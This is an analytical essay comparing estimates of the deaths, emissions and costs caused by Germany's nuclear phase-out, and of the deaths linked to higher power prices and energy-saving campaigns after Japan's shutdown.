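They report that this cuts the total from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion. Subtracting $8.7 billion and adding $3.3 billion gives $6.8 billion, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Either way, the cost falls by nearly half while the number of deaths stays the same. Better pollution measurements cannot settle which valuation of those deaths is right.

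Even if the VSL were zero, running costs, climate damage and illness would add up to about $3.5 billion a year, after subtracting the estimated savings on accident risk and waste.

These annual figures leave out capital costs. The closures avoided the investment needed to keep the reactors running into the 2030s, about €500 million per reactor, or €8.5 billion in all. But Knopf and colleagues estimated that the phase-out would require 8 gigawatts of extra fossil-fuel capacity by 2030, which Jarvis and colleagues price at $8 billion for gas plants and $28 billion for coal plants. The net effect ranges from a saving of $2 billion to a cost of $18 billion. This is a one-time sum, and even the largest saving is well below the working paper's total for a single year.

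### Two counts of the dead

Jarvis and colleagues estimated the deaths in two ways, and the answers differ by about a factor of two.

In their preferred method, Jarvis and colleagues multiplied each plant's extra fuel use by its recorded emission rates for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles, then applied an estimate of the health damage per tonne at that location. The damage figures came partly from *Last Gasp* (2018), a report on about 400 of Europe's largest coal plants by Europe Beyond Coal, an alliance that campaigns against coal power. Only about a tenth of the plants in the German data had their own damage figures, so for the others they used those of the nearest plant that did, on average 29 kilometres away. This method produced the estimates of 1,142 deaths and $8.7 billion.

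As a check, the working paper also estimated deaths using air pollution monitors. It matched each plant to its three nearest monitors and estimated how much pollution rose on days when the plant produced more. It then multiplied this by the extra output due to the closures and converted the result into deaths with the ESCAPE risk ratios. PM2.5 rose by an average of 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre near all plants and 0.8 near hard coal plants, which gave 493 deaths a year. The paper values the damage at $4.3 billion in its text and $4.7 billion in its tables, but 493 deaths at $7.9 million each would be $3.9 billion.

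The monitor method gives a lower count partly because it assumes that only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5 percent of Germany's population, breathe the extra pollution. This leaves out everyone farther downwind. The method also covers fewer pollutants. It omits sulphur dioxide because the ESCAPE project offered no risk ratio for it and nearby monitors showed no link between the gas and a plant's output. Sulphur dioxide is the source of most coal PM2.5, so the method misses much of the harm.

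The monitor figure may not be a lower limit, because the method may overstate the harm close to the plants. On cold, still days people use more electricity, wind turbines produce less, and smoke from home heating and traffic lingers near the ground. Coal plants also run hard on those days. The regression adjusts for the month, the year and the plant but not for daily weather, so it may attribute pollution from other sources to the plants. This could explain why the method produces 43 percent as many deaths while covering only 7.5 percent of the population.

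Both methods put the death toll in the hundreds or more each year and attribute most of it to hard coal, but Jarvis and colleagues overstate the agreement when they call the two sets of results "remarkably consistent". The estimate from reported emissions is probably closer to the truth, because it tracks pollution over longer distances.

The two methods and two values of a statistical life together give a wide range of costs. The monitor totals below are the working paper's total with its cost of deaths replaced.

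| Method and VSL | Cost of deaths ($ billion a year) | Total ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions, $7.9 million | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| Monitors, $7.9 million | 4.3 to 4.7 | about 8 |
| Reported emissions, $3 million | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Monitors, $3 million | 1.5 | about 5 |

The published range of €3 to €8 billion, or roughly $3.4 to $9 billion, is lower at both ends, but the two ranges largely overlap.

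Later estimates of the death toll vary even more. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by keeping its reactors. The campaign group WePlanet, in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), attributes 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of emissions to the phase-out by March 2026. The working paper's rate of 1,142 deaths a year would give about 17,000 over the fifteen years to that date. That is only a rough guide, because more reactors closed after 2017 and coal plants did not keep polluting at the same rate. WePlanet's death toll is about four times that of Pineda and colleagues. A few extra years can't explain a gap that wide, but it may depend on what each assumes about the plants that would otherwise have run.

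### Who paid and who gained

The closures raised the average wholesale price of electricity by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 3.9 percent, though the increase reached about $8 in some months. Wholesale prices make up only about a quarter of what German households and small businesses pay for electricity. The rest is network charges, taxes and subsidies for renewables. If suppliers passed on the whole increase, retail bills would rise by about 1 percent.

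These buyers and power companies shared the $1.6 billion increase in running costs. Revenue from nuclear and fossil-fuel plants and foreign trade rose by about $0.7 billion a year, which buyers paid. The companies bore the other $0.9 billion as lower operating profits. Owners of wind and solar plants were largely unaffected by the higher price because the government guaranteed them a fixed payment for their electricity.

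The closures shifted profits from nuclear plants to coal plants. Annual operating profits fell by $1.6 billion at nuclear plants, but rose by about $0.4 billion (17 percent) at lignite plants and about $0.3 billion (64 percent) at hard coal plants. The four large companies that owned Germany's reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, so they recovered some of the loss. They opposed the closures but had less at stake than the nuclear losses alone suggest, partly because running the reactors into the 2030s would have required them to pay a nuclear fuel tax that took much of the profit.

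The economists Kunz and Weigt concluded that the first closures had modest effects on the electricity market and caused no major disturbance. The small price increase that Jarvis and colleagues found is consistent with that. But prices and blackouts don't measure deaths from smoke. International Business Times' *Germany Prepares To Phase Out Nuclear Power, But At What Cost?* reported Jarvis's remark that these deaths were by far the largest cost, while most of the debate had been about electricity prices and carbon emissions.

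The closures did the most harm to people living near or downwind of the coal plants that ran harder, mostly in the industrial west and south. Climate damage falls on people everywhere, many of them not yet born, so Germans did not bear the whole $12.2 billion. The 1,142 extra deaths a year raised the average German's annual risk of dying by about 1 in 72,000. Few people would notice a risk that small or a 1 percent rise in their electricity bill, and in a 2015 survey 81 percent of residents supported the phase-out.

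## Would Germany have burned less coal with its reactors running?

German nuclear output fell by 76 TWh between 2010 and 2020, while output from wind, solar and other renewables rose by 150 TWh. Graichen and Hein (2021) conclude in *10 years after Fukushima*, a set of short answers from the think tank Agora Energiewende, that renewables made up for the lost nuclear power twice over. Power-sector emissions did not rise. After the last reactors closed in April 2023, Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2024) reported that Germany's coal use had dropped to its lowest level in 60 years, and the solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE (2024) concluded that renewables had replaced nuclear power.

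All of this can be true even if the closures kept a great deal of coal burning. Suppose a country gets 100 TWh a year from coal and 50 from reactors, then builds wind farms that produce 50. Coal stays at 100 if the country closes the reactors and falls to 50 if it keeps them. Someone who looks only at the first case will see that wind replaced nuclear power and coal did not rise, even though the country is burning twice as much coal as it would have with the reactors running.

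Graichen and Hein agree that coal-fired generation would have fallen sooner if the reactors had stayed open and renewables had grown at the same pace. But they consider it "highly questionable" that renewables would have grown so quickly without the phase-out. In the example, if the country built the wind farms only because it was closing its reactors, keeping the reactors would have left coal at 100, and the closures would have caused no extra coal burning.

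### Did the phase-out speed up wind and solar power?

Jarvis and colleagues tested this objection by rerunning their no-closure case with less renewable power. They based the reduction on official targets. In 2010 Germany planned to get at least 30 percent of its electricity from renewables by 2020, and after the phase-out decision it raised the target to 35 percent. The difference was roughly 30 TWh a year, and they phased in the reduction gradually.

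| Cost of the phase-out ($ billion a year) | Main estimate | If the phase-out brought 30 TWh of extra renewables |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs of power plants, including trade | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Total, with smaller items | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The total falls by only 15 percent, largely because the reactors stopped at once while the extra wind and solar power arrived gradually.

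Jarvis and colleagues call 30 TWh an upper bound. Owners of wind and solar plants received a guaranteed price, so the small rise in wholesale prices after the closures gave them no new reason to build. The closures could have led to more building only through policy, such as the higher target.

The bound is less firm than that suggests, because Germany beat both targets. By Graichen and Hein's count, renewables supplied 45 percent of its electricity in 2020, 15 points above the 2010 plan. If five points equal 30 TWh, fifteen equal about 90 TWh, more than the nuclear output lost by then. Crediting the phase-out with all the growth beyond the 2010 plan would imply that it was no longer adding to coal use by 2020. That assumption is very generous, because wind and solar power were getting cheaper anyway and the pandemic cut electricity demand in 2020, which raised the share that renewables supplied.

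The objection is much weaker for 2011 to 2017. Wind, solar and hydroelectric output rose by 96 TWh between 2010 and 2017. If it rose steadily, it averaged about 55 TWh above its 2010 level over those years, while the closures removed about 53 TWh a year. The phase-out would therefore have had to cause nearly all of the growth in renewables to leave coal use unchanged. Before Fukushima, Germany was already paying guaranteed prices for renewable power and planning to nearly double renewables' 2010 share of 17 percent.

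If the objection is right and the phase-out was the reason for building extra wind and solar plants, the money spent on them is also a cost of the phase-out. The $10.4 billion figure does not include it.

Jarvis and colleagues also adjusted for fossil-fuel plants. To match the forecast that the phase-out would require 8 gigawatts of extra capacity by 2030, they removed 0.4 gigawatts a year from the no-closure case by opening some plants later and closing others earlier. In that case, for example, the large Moorburg coal plant opens in 2018 instead of 2015. Most of the plants affected burned coal, so this change should make the phase-out look more harmful, if it makes much difference at all. Deschenes describes the published version's results as robust across a variety of specifications.

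### A nuclear plan without wind farms

*What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) compares Germany's actual policy from 2002 to 2022 with two alternatives. In one, Germany keeps all the reactors it had in 2002 and builds no wind or solar plants. Emblemsvåg, who supports nuclear power, assumes that the reactors would have run at 90 percent of capacity and produced 185.6 TWh a year. Wind and solar plants actually produced 181.8 TWh in 2022, so emissions would have been almost the same. On these assumptions, Germany would have saved money by keeping its reactors but burned about as much coal.

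Emblemsvåg's headline result, a 73 percent cut, comes from the other alternative, in which Germany also builds new reactors. Fossil-fuel generation in 2022 then falls from 216 TWh to 59 TWh. He scaled the construction pace from China's nuclear programme, with the first new German reactor running in 2010. For costs, he averaged two very different projects: Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, which took 199 months to build and cost three times as much as planned, and Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, where four reactors took 12 years. He left out the cost of finance, which is high for plants that take so long to build, and assumed that the political decisions were already settled. The 73 percent figure is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of closing existing reactors.

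In his cost comparison, Emblemsvåg put the cost of Germany's energy transition at €696 billion by adding €387 billion spent on wind and solar power to about €310 billion in subsidies. In *Critical response to the scientific article*, Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at three Fraunhofer institutes object that the subsidies paid for much of that spending, so he counted the same money twice. They give the example of a student who pays €300 a month for a car, with €200 of it coming from his parents. By Emblemsvåg's method, the car would cost €500 a month.

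It is right to leave out the subsidies, and doing so matters far more for the plan with new reactors than for the plan that kept the old ones. Without the subsidies, the energy transition cost €387 billion. The plan with new reactors would have cost €364 billion, so its advantage shrinks from €332 billion to €23 billion, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Keeping the old reactors would have cost about €91 billion over the twenty years, so that plan still looks nearly €300 billion cheaper than the transition.

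In a comment posted with an announcement by the International Journal of Sustainable Energy, a writer who is evidently Emblemsvåg tells critics that he left out several costs to avoid double counting. He adds that no inaccuracy could overturn so large a result, and promises a better estimate. His claim about inaccuracy holds up for the old reactors but not for the new ones.

### Cheap coal, cheap permits and the European cap

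Graichen and Hein also blame the low price of carbon. Power companies in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and for years these permits were very cheap. German emissions barely fell before 2015, and coal emissions dropped substantially only once permit prices began to rise. In the meantime, German coal plants sold more and more power to neighbouring countries.

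The permit price can change which plant runs first. A coal plant emits about 0.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.53, according to the emission factors WePlanet uses. At €5 a tonne, roughly the price in the mid-2010s, permits cost a coal plant only €2 more per megawatt-hour than a gas plant. At €78, the price in September 2025, the difference is €31, which can be enough to make gas plants run before coal plants.

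Low carbon permit prices help explain why coal replaced so much of the lost nuclear power. With expensive permits, gas would have replaced more of it and fewer people would have died. But permit prices don't account for the estimated effect of the closures, because Jarvis and colleagues used the actual fuel and carbon prices in both of their runs. The harm came from the combination of the closures and low permit prices, and Germany could have reduced it by changing either policy.

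The permit system also makes it hard to say how much carbon dioxide the closures added. The EU caps the total number of permits, so if a German coal plant uses a million more, other companies have a million fewer and must cut their own emissions. If the cap is binding, total European emissions don't change. In that case, the amount those companies spend on cutting emissions replaces the $1.8 billion a year of climate damage that Jarvis and colleagues counted. Removing the climate damage entirely would lower their total from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

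In practice the cap was loose for much of the 2010s. I4CE, a French climate research institute, forecast in *German nuclear phase-out* (2011) that German power-sector emissions would rise from 324 to 468 million tonnes by 2020 and push up the permit price. Knopf and colleagues found instead that permit prices had fallen since the phase-out decision. Kharecha and Sato reported in *Examining the human health and environmental consequences of post-Fukushima energy choices* (2019) that emissions rose for the first three years after the accident, but that both Germany and Japan had cut them since 2013.

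Companies can save spare permits for later. Extra emissions from German coal plants used up permits that companies might otherwise have used in the 2020s, so some of the increase may only have moved emissions forward in time. But since 2019 the EU has been withdrawing part of the surplus, and since 2023 it has cancelled some of the permits it withdrew. If Germany had burned less coal, the surplus would have been larger and the EU might have cancelled more permits, making the reduction permanent. The net addition to Europe's emissions is therefore between zero and the full 36 million tonnes a year.

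A cap on carbon leaves most of the cost unchanged, because it does not stop smoke from harming people near a German plant. The cap could move some of the harm, though. If German companies bought up the permits and a Polish coal plant ran less as a result, people near that plant would breathe cleaner air.

WePlanet's report counts the permits as a separate cost. It multiplies 950 million tonnes by €78, the 2025 price, to get €74 billion, or about €1,800 per household. This overstates the burden, because it applies that price to years when permits cost a small fraction of it. Governments also sell many of the permits, so part of the money goes back to the public budget.

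### Which plan would Germany have followed?

Every estimate of the phase-out's cost depends on how long the reactors would otherwise have run, and researchers have made very different assumptions about that.

| Baseline | When the reactors would have closed | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of 2000 | After an average of 32 years, the last around 2022 | None of the estimates here |
| Extension of 2010 | 8 or 14 years later, the last in the 2030s | Keppler; close to Jarvis and colleagues |
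| Output of 2010, continued without end | Never | WePlanet |
| Reactors of 2002 at 90 percent of capacity | Never | Emblemsvåg |

The 2011 decision changed little compared with the 2000 plan. Seven of the eight reactors that stopped in March 2011 had started up before 1980, so they were at or near the average lifetime of 32 years set by the plan. The plan capped output rather than age, so a reactor that had run less could have stayed open longer, but only by a few years. Both schedules ended in about 2022.

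Keppler (2012), in *The economic costs of the nuclear phase-out in Germany*, compared the phase-out with the policy in place just before March 2011, which included the extension of reactor lifetimes. His slide in *Impacts of German Nuclear Phase-Out*, for the Paris research centre CGEMP, puts the lost output at 1,804 TWh. That is about twelve and a half years of output from all 17 reactors at 80 percent of capacity, roughly what extensions of 8 or 14 years would add. Generating this power would have cost €30.2 billion with the reactors, including €8.5 billion for refurbishment, and €75.8 billion without them. Keppler adds €12.6 billion that consumers lose through higher prices, for a total of €58 billion, not counting deaths from smoke. Most of the consumers' loss is a gain to the owners of other power plants, so the cost to Germany as a whole is closer to €46 billion.

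The extension is the right baseline for judging what Merkel's government did in 2011, because it was the law at the time. It is a weaker guide to what would have happened later, because it was only a few months old and had strong opponents. A later government might have reversed it even without an accident. If the chance of that was one in two, the expected harm from the 2011 decision would be well below the harm measured against the full extension.

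Assuming that the reactors would have run indefinitely, rather than only until the end of the extension, makes little difference for 2011 to 2017, because most of the oldest reactors would still have been within their eight extra years, but it makes a large difference by the 2020s. WePlanet subtracts each year's nuclear output from the 132.9 TWh produced in 2010 and counts the difference as lost, even for 2025, although no German law had ever allowed the oldest reactors to run that long. More than a quarter of the lost output it counts falls after the end of 2023.

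WePlanet's method does avoid one problem in the estimate by Jarvis and colleagues. Of the eight reactors closed in 2011, Brunsbüttel had been idle since 2007 and Krümmel since 2009. Together they made up about a quarter of the closed capacity. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that all eight would have run at 80 percent of capacity, which comes to about 15 TWh a year for these two. This seems too high, because in their hourly data nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatts after the shutdown, about what the other six reactors would have produced at 80 percent. If the two idle reactors had never restarted, the phase-out removed perhaps a quarter less electricity than the working paper assumes, and the estimated cost falls by a similar share.

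### Deaths and carbon per terawatt-hour

Dividing each estimate by the electricity lost removes the effect of the different periods and baselines. Dividing deaths by carbon dioxide emissions brings in two more estimates.

| Estimate | Lost output | Deaths per TWh lost | Million tonnes of CO₂ per TWh lost | Deaths per million tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues, reported emissions | 53.2 TWh a year, 2011–2017 | 21 | 0.68 | 31 |
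| Jarvis and colleagues, pollution monitors | 53.2 TWh a year, 2011–2017 | 9 | 0.68 | 14 |
| WePlanet | 1,086 TWh, 2011 to March 2026 | 23 | 0.87 | 26 |
| Pineda and colleagues | | | | 25 |
| Kharecha and Sato, Japan and Germany | | | | 12 |

The death rates in the working paper's preferred estimate and in WePlanet's report are similar, at 21 and 23 per TWh, but this is partly a coincidence, because two differences between them nearly cancel. WePlanet, working with the Anthropocene Institute, another group that campaigns for nuclear power, assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output up to 2023, while Jarvis and colleagues put the share at about 65 percent. But WePlanet uses a lower death rate for coal power, 24.5 per TWh from a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, while the working paper's results imply about 32 for hard coal. Combining WePlanet's death rate for coal with the coal share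 found by Jarvis and colleagues gives only about 16 deaths per TWh, and the opposite combination gives about 31.

WePlanet's carbon figure is higher because WePlanet attributes more of the replacement power to coal. The working paper's figure is probably a little low, since it leaves out emissions from the foreign power plants that supplied some of that power.

The same comparison helps explain the gap between WePlanet's 24,000 deaths and the 5,800 of Pineda and colleagues, whose preprint shares two authors with the WePlanet report and is the source of the report's 98 percent coal share. Both put the harm from coal power at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, but they differ on how much coal power the phase-out caused. At WePlanet's death rate, 5,800 deaths correspond to about 240 TWh of coal power, while WePlanet counts about 1,000 TWh.

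WePlanet's estimate may be too high, at least for recent years. Münch, one of the report's authors, notes in WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* that German coal plants produced 97 TWh in 2024. The report counts 132.9 TWh of nuclear output as lost that year, and its emissions figure implies that coal replaced about 77 TWh of it and gas the rest. On these figures, keeping the reactors would have cut Germany's coal power in 2024 by about four-fifths and its gas power by more than 50 TWh. That assumes Germany would have built as many wind and solar plants and exported none of the extra nuclear power. The least certain part of the death toll is the 5,000 or so deaths added since an earlier version of the report, which stopped at 2023 and counted 19,200.

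Kharecha and Sato made the assumption behind many of these figures explicit. They calculated that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths and 2,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut coal power by as much as they cut nuclear power. Neither government planned to do this, so the calculation shows only what was possible. The results for the two countries are hard to separate, but Kharecha and Sato also estimated that Germany alone could still avoid up to 16,000 deaths and 1,100 million tonnes by 2035 if it closed coal plants instead of its remaining reactors. That is about 15 deaths per million tonnes, or 13 per TWh of coal power, roughly half of WePlanet's rate.

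The German estimates therefore range from about 9 to 23 deaths per TWh of lost nuclear output, and all of them include some extra coal burning.

### The last three reactors

Germany closed its last three reactors when gas was scarce and renewables supplied about half of its power. They produced 29.5 TWh in their last year, according to Innovation4E's *One Year after the Nuclear Phase-Out in Germany* (2024). Keeping them open from the end of 2022 to mid-April 2023 gave researchers a small experiment.

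*Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out* compares the extension with a simulated market without the reactors and finds that the extension cut German carbon dioxide emissions by 3.3 million tonnes. The reactors produced 6.7 TWh in 2023, so the reduction was about 0.5 million tonnes per TWh, somewhat less than in 2011 to 2017. The extension also lowered average German electricity prices by almost €9 per megawatt-hour, a far larger effect than the $1.80 Jarvis and colleagues estimated for the earlier closures, because the reactors displaced very expensive gas.

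A study by Green Planet Energy (2023), a supplier of renewable power, found a smaller effect. The extension cut gas and coal generation by only 1.2 TWh each, which would save about 1.7 million tonnes of CO2. The study period began in November 2022, when the operators were holding back fuel so that the reactors could keep running into the new year. From then until April, the reactors ran at 63 to 75 percent of capacity. Part of the extension therefore moved output from one winter month to another, which a study that begins in January leaves out.

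After the closures, OSW (2023), a Polish research institute, predicted that coal plants would generate more, but coal use fell. Fraunhofer ISE attributes the fall in fossil-fuel generation to energy savings, lower demand, households using their own solar power, and imports. Imports deserve particular attention because buying power from abroad moves some of the emissions there.

*Cross-border impacts of nuclear phase-out policies on the European power system* (Vargas Aranda, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) models 36 countries hour by hour in 2030, using 34 different years of weather. Most of the team works at the CEA, France's state atomic energy commission. The paper compares a Europe in which Germany and Belgium have closed all their reactors with one in which each country has kept 4 gigawatts. In the model, keeping them cuts European emissions by 16.4 million tonnes a year, and 44 percent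 of the cut takes place outside the two countries. Of the 26 TWh that the German reactors would produce, 14 replace other generation in Germany and nearly 12 reduce imports or go abroad. France, Britain and Denmark lose money because they would sell their own low-carbon power at lower prices.

The saving is about 0.3 million tonnes per TWh, less than half the rate for 2011 to 2017, even though this model counts emissions across Europe. By 2030 wind and solar plants will meet more of the demand, so an extra reactor will often displace gas or power that was already clean. The model assumes the same wind and solar plants whether or not the reactors stay open. If Germany would have built fewer of them with its reactors running, as Graichen and Hein suspect, the saving would be even smaller.

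## How did Japan's shutdown affect deaths?

In Germany, other power plants and foreign trade made up for the closed reactors, so the estimated deaths came from air pollution. Japan's reactors had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity, and by May 2012 all of them had stopped. Power companies brought old coal, gas and oil plants back into use, but supplies were still short in summer. Japan closed the gap by using less electricity, partly because prices rose and partly because the government asked people to save power.

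Saving electricity can be dangerous in Japan because most homes use air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. People who cut back live in colder rooms in winter and hotter ones in summer, and old people tolerate both badly. The resulting deaths would occur even if the plants that replaced nuclear power caused no air pollution.

Two studies estimate that Japan's nuclear shutdown led to extra deaths. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) links higher electricity prices to extra deaths in very cold weather. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) links the government's energy-saving campaigns to extra deaths, mostly in hot weather.

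### Higher bills in cold weather

At the time of the shutdown, each of Japan's ten regions had a single power company serving households, and it needed the government's permission to change its rates. Electricity prices had been similar across the regions but diverged after the reactors stopped, as Neidell and colleagues show in a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*.

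| Region | Nuclear share of electricity before 2011 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai (around Osaka) | 44% | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

The replacement fuel also affected how much prices rose. Shikoku had relied heavily on nuclear power, but its prices rose much less because it switched mostly to cheap coal. Tariffs followed the companies' costs, so a change in local demand is unlikely to explain the price rises. This allows the study to use them to estimate the effect of higher prices.

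Neidell and colleagues used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. They first estimated how households responded to electricity prices. A 10 percent price rise cut electricity use by about 2.5 percent in winter and 1.8 percent in summer, with a delay of about two months, by which time families had seen their bills. Heating a room from 0°C to 20°C costs roughly twice as much as cooling it from 35°C to 25°C, so people have more reason to cut back in winter. They can also put on warm clothes in the cold, but they have fewer alternatives in the heat.

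They estimated that each hour below freezing raised a city's death rate by 0.028 percent compared with an hour at 15–19°C. They also found that a 10 percent rise in electricity prices added about 0.01 percentage points to this effect, making it about a third larger. Hot weather had little effect on deaths at any price, probably because about 90 percent of homes had air conditioning.

On these estimates, freezing weather killed 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities. Higher prices caused 320 of those deaths each year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths, or about 1,100 a year. He and Tanaka quote the same annual figure from the published article.

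The estimate of 320 deaths could be too low or too high. It corresponds to an average price rise of 5.8 percent a year. Four such rises compound to about 25 percent, in line with the table, but the calculation appears to apply only one year's rise to each year. If so, using the accumulated rise would make the estimate about two and a half times as large. But the shutdown did not cause the whole price rise. Prices also rose 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no reactors. He and Tanaka attribute about 35 percent of the national increase to more expensive imported fuel and 20 percent to a surcharge for renewable energy, and they doubt that the accident affected either. If both corrections are right, they roughly cancel.

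The national figure also assumes that people elsewhere respond like residents of big cities, which is doubtful because rural populations are older and many northern households heat with kerosene or gas. The 21 cities in the study lie in only seven regions, and cities in the same region pay the same electricity price, so the evidence rests on only seven price histories. Higher prices made hours below freezing more deadly but had no clear effect on hours at 0–4°C, which also raise the death rate. The finding did hold up in several checks, including leaving out the two northern regions and adjusting for air pollution and wind chill.

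### Saving campaigns and summer heat

The government set regional targets for cutting summer electricity use from 2010 levels, based mainly on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. Kansai's target averaged 10 percent. Chubu, which had used little nuclear power, had an average target of 3.4 percent, and Okinawa had none. Across the population, the target averaged 8.2 percent from 2011 to 2015.

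The targets were voluntary for households, but in one survey in the Tokyo area, 95 percent of people knew about the energy-saving campaigns and 71 percent had set their air conditioners to a higher temperature. A 2015 government poster, translated in the *Online Appendix for Energy Saving May Kill*, advised households that setting the air conditioner to 28°C would save 10 percent of their electricity, and that switching it off and using a fan would save 50 percent. It also warned the elderly about heatstroke.

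He and Tanaka tested whether heat became more deadly where the saving targets were higher. They used monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures (local government areas), leaving out the three that the earthquake and tsunami damaged most. They counted the days in each temperature band for each month, then compared that month with the same month in other years in the same prefecture. The number of very hot days Osaka has in a given August is largely a matter of chance. Suppose six extra hot days are followed by 20 extra deaths in an August before the accident, but by 50 in an August when Osaka has a saving target. If nothing similar happens in prefectures without a target, the saving campaign is a plausible cause of the difference.

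They found that a day with an average temperature above 30°C added 0.09 deaths per 100,000 people without a target and 0.25 with the average target. For days of 25–30°C, the figure rose from 0.04 to 0.10. All the extra deaths were among people over 65, and about 70 percent were from heart, circulatory and lung diseases. Ambulance crews also carried more heatstroke patients, including younger adults. With the average target, each day above 30°C brought 49 percent more of these cases.

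He and Tanaka estimate that saving electricity caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year, or 0.7 percent of all deaths in Japan. About 60 percent of these premature deaths, 4,500 to 5,000, happened in summer and the rest in cold weather. The news site Context described all 7,710 as heat-related, which overstates the summer toll.

Two tests support the result. Before the accident, hot days were no more deadly in regions that later received high targets than in other regions. When He and Tanaka randomly shuffled the targets among prefectures and months 1,000 times, fewer than 5 percent of the resulting estimates were as large as the actual estimate.

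The summer death toll is less certain, because most of the deaths in it came a month or two after the heat. He and Tanaka have good reason to include these later deaths, since heat may kill some people who would have died within weeks anyway and may weaken others who die later. Multiplying their estimates for each kind of day by the number of such days shows how much including the later deaths matters.

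| Average temperature of the day | Days a year | Extra deaths per 100,000 people per day, same month only | Including the next two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30°C | 55 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Above 30°C | 3 | 0.077 | 0.152 |
| Extra deaths a year across Japan | | about 600 | about 5,000 |

About nine-tenths of the summer deaths come from ordinary hot days, which are common. The effect of those days on deaths in the same month is too small to distinguish from zero. A long, hot summer without air conditioning could plausibly weaken old people enough to kill them in the autumn, but counting only deaths in the same month as the heat would make the summer toll about an eighth as large.

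### A study that found fewer heat deaths

By contrast, the earlier *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) compared the warm seasons of 2008–2010 with those of 2011 and 2012 and found fewer heat deaths in the 15 prefectures where electricity use had fallen by more than 10 percent. The researchers had expected more. In those prefectures, the risk of death on the hottest 1 percent of days was 17 percent higher than on a typical warm-season day before the earthquake, and 6 percent higher afterwards. This extra risk barely changed in the other 32 prefectures. Within Tokyo, heat was no more deadly on days when people saved more electricity.

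Kim and colleagues suggest that public advice protected people. Along with the requests to save power, campaigns told people to drink enough water, wear hats and hang blinds over their windows. Another possibility is that heat had been unusually deadly in the 15 prefectures in 2008–2010 and the risk then returned to normal. Afterwards, the risk there was about the same as in the other prefectures.

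Kim and colleagues followed deaths for only ten days after the heat, so they would miss the later deaths that make up most of He and Tanaka's total. Their data also end in 2012, before the years in which He and Tanaka found the largest effects, 2013 to 2015.

These differences do not remove the conflict. Households in the Tokyo area ran their air conditioners for 25 percent fewer hours a day in the summer of 2011, so if saving electricity were very deadly, heat deaths there should have risen immediately. Prices may partly explain why the deaths come later in He and Tanaka's results, because power companies needed nearly two years to get their main tariff increases approved. The summer toll could therefore be anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand deaths a year.

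*Reducing Health Risks from Extreme Temperatures in the Elderly* (Ko, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up and reused He and Tanaka's death records. It found that extreme temperatures killed fewer people over 65 where more homes had solar panels, which lower electricity bills. This fits the idea that affordable power protects old people, but it is not an independent replication. To separate the effect of the panels from other differences between places, Ko relied partly on the previous year's electricity prices, which may affect deaths directly and not only through the panels.

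### Why the totals differ and cannot be added

The two studies agree more closely on winter deaths than their headline estimates suggest. He and Tanaka's figures imply roughly 3,000 deaths a year in cold weather, compared with about 1,100 for Neidell and colleagues. He and Tanaka calculate that prices explain 40 to 70 percent of the electricity that people saved in winter. If deaths are proportional to savings, prices caused 1,200 to 2,100 of the 3,000 deaths. In their appendix, they use machine learning to estimate the share due to prices and get 13 to 33 percent, which gives 400 to 1,000 deaths. Neidell and colleagues' estimate of 1,100 falls between these ranges.

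The two studies disagree about summer mainly because they examined different causes. He and Tanaka estimate that summer electricity use was 14.3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and that prices were 16.8 percent higher than before the accident. For prices alone to explain the reduction, households would have had to respond far more strongly than in any of the studies He and Tanaka reviewed. Prices explain only about 10 to 30 percent of it. The rest came from public appeals, social pressure and fear of blackouts, and the campaigns concentrated on air conditioning from July to September. Neidell and colleagues deliberately adjusted for the change in saving habits after the earthquake when they estimated how households responded to price, so their method was not designed to capture the effect of the campaigns.

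Adding 7,710 and 1,100 would count some deaths twice. The saving targets are a proxy for everything that made people use less electricity, including higher prices, and regions that lost a lot of nuclear power tended to have both high targets and large price rises. The 7,710 is an estimate of the combined harm, while the 1,100 covers only the part due to prices.

Any deaths from smoke would add to either figure. He and Tanaka found no clear link between energy-saving targets and air pollution, and note that Japan's fossil-fuel plants are far from city centres. But they measured airborne dust that includes coarse particles, not PM2.5, and their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a pollution increase of several percent. Kharecha and Sato's combined estimate for Japan and Germany does include deaths from smoke.

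He and Tanaka estimate that Japan used 84 TWh less electricity a year than it otherwise would have. Dividing 7,710 deaths by 84 TWh gives about 92 deaths per TWh saved, compared with 9 to 23 per TWh of lost nuclear output in Germany. If the full estimate is right, using less electricity in Japan did more harm per TWh than replacing nuclear power mostly with coal did in Germany.

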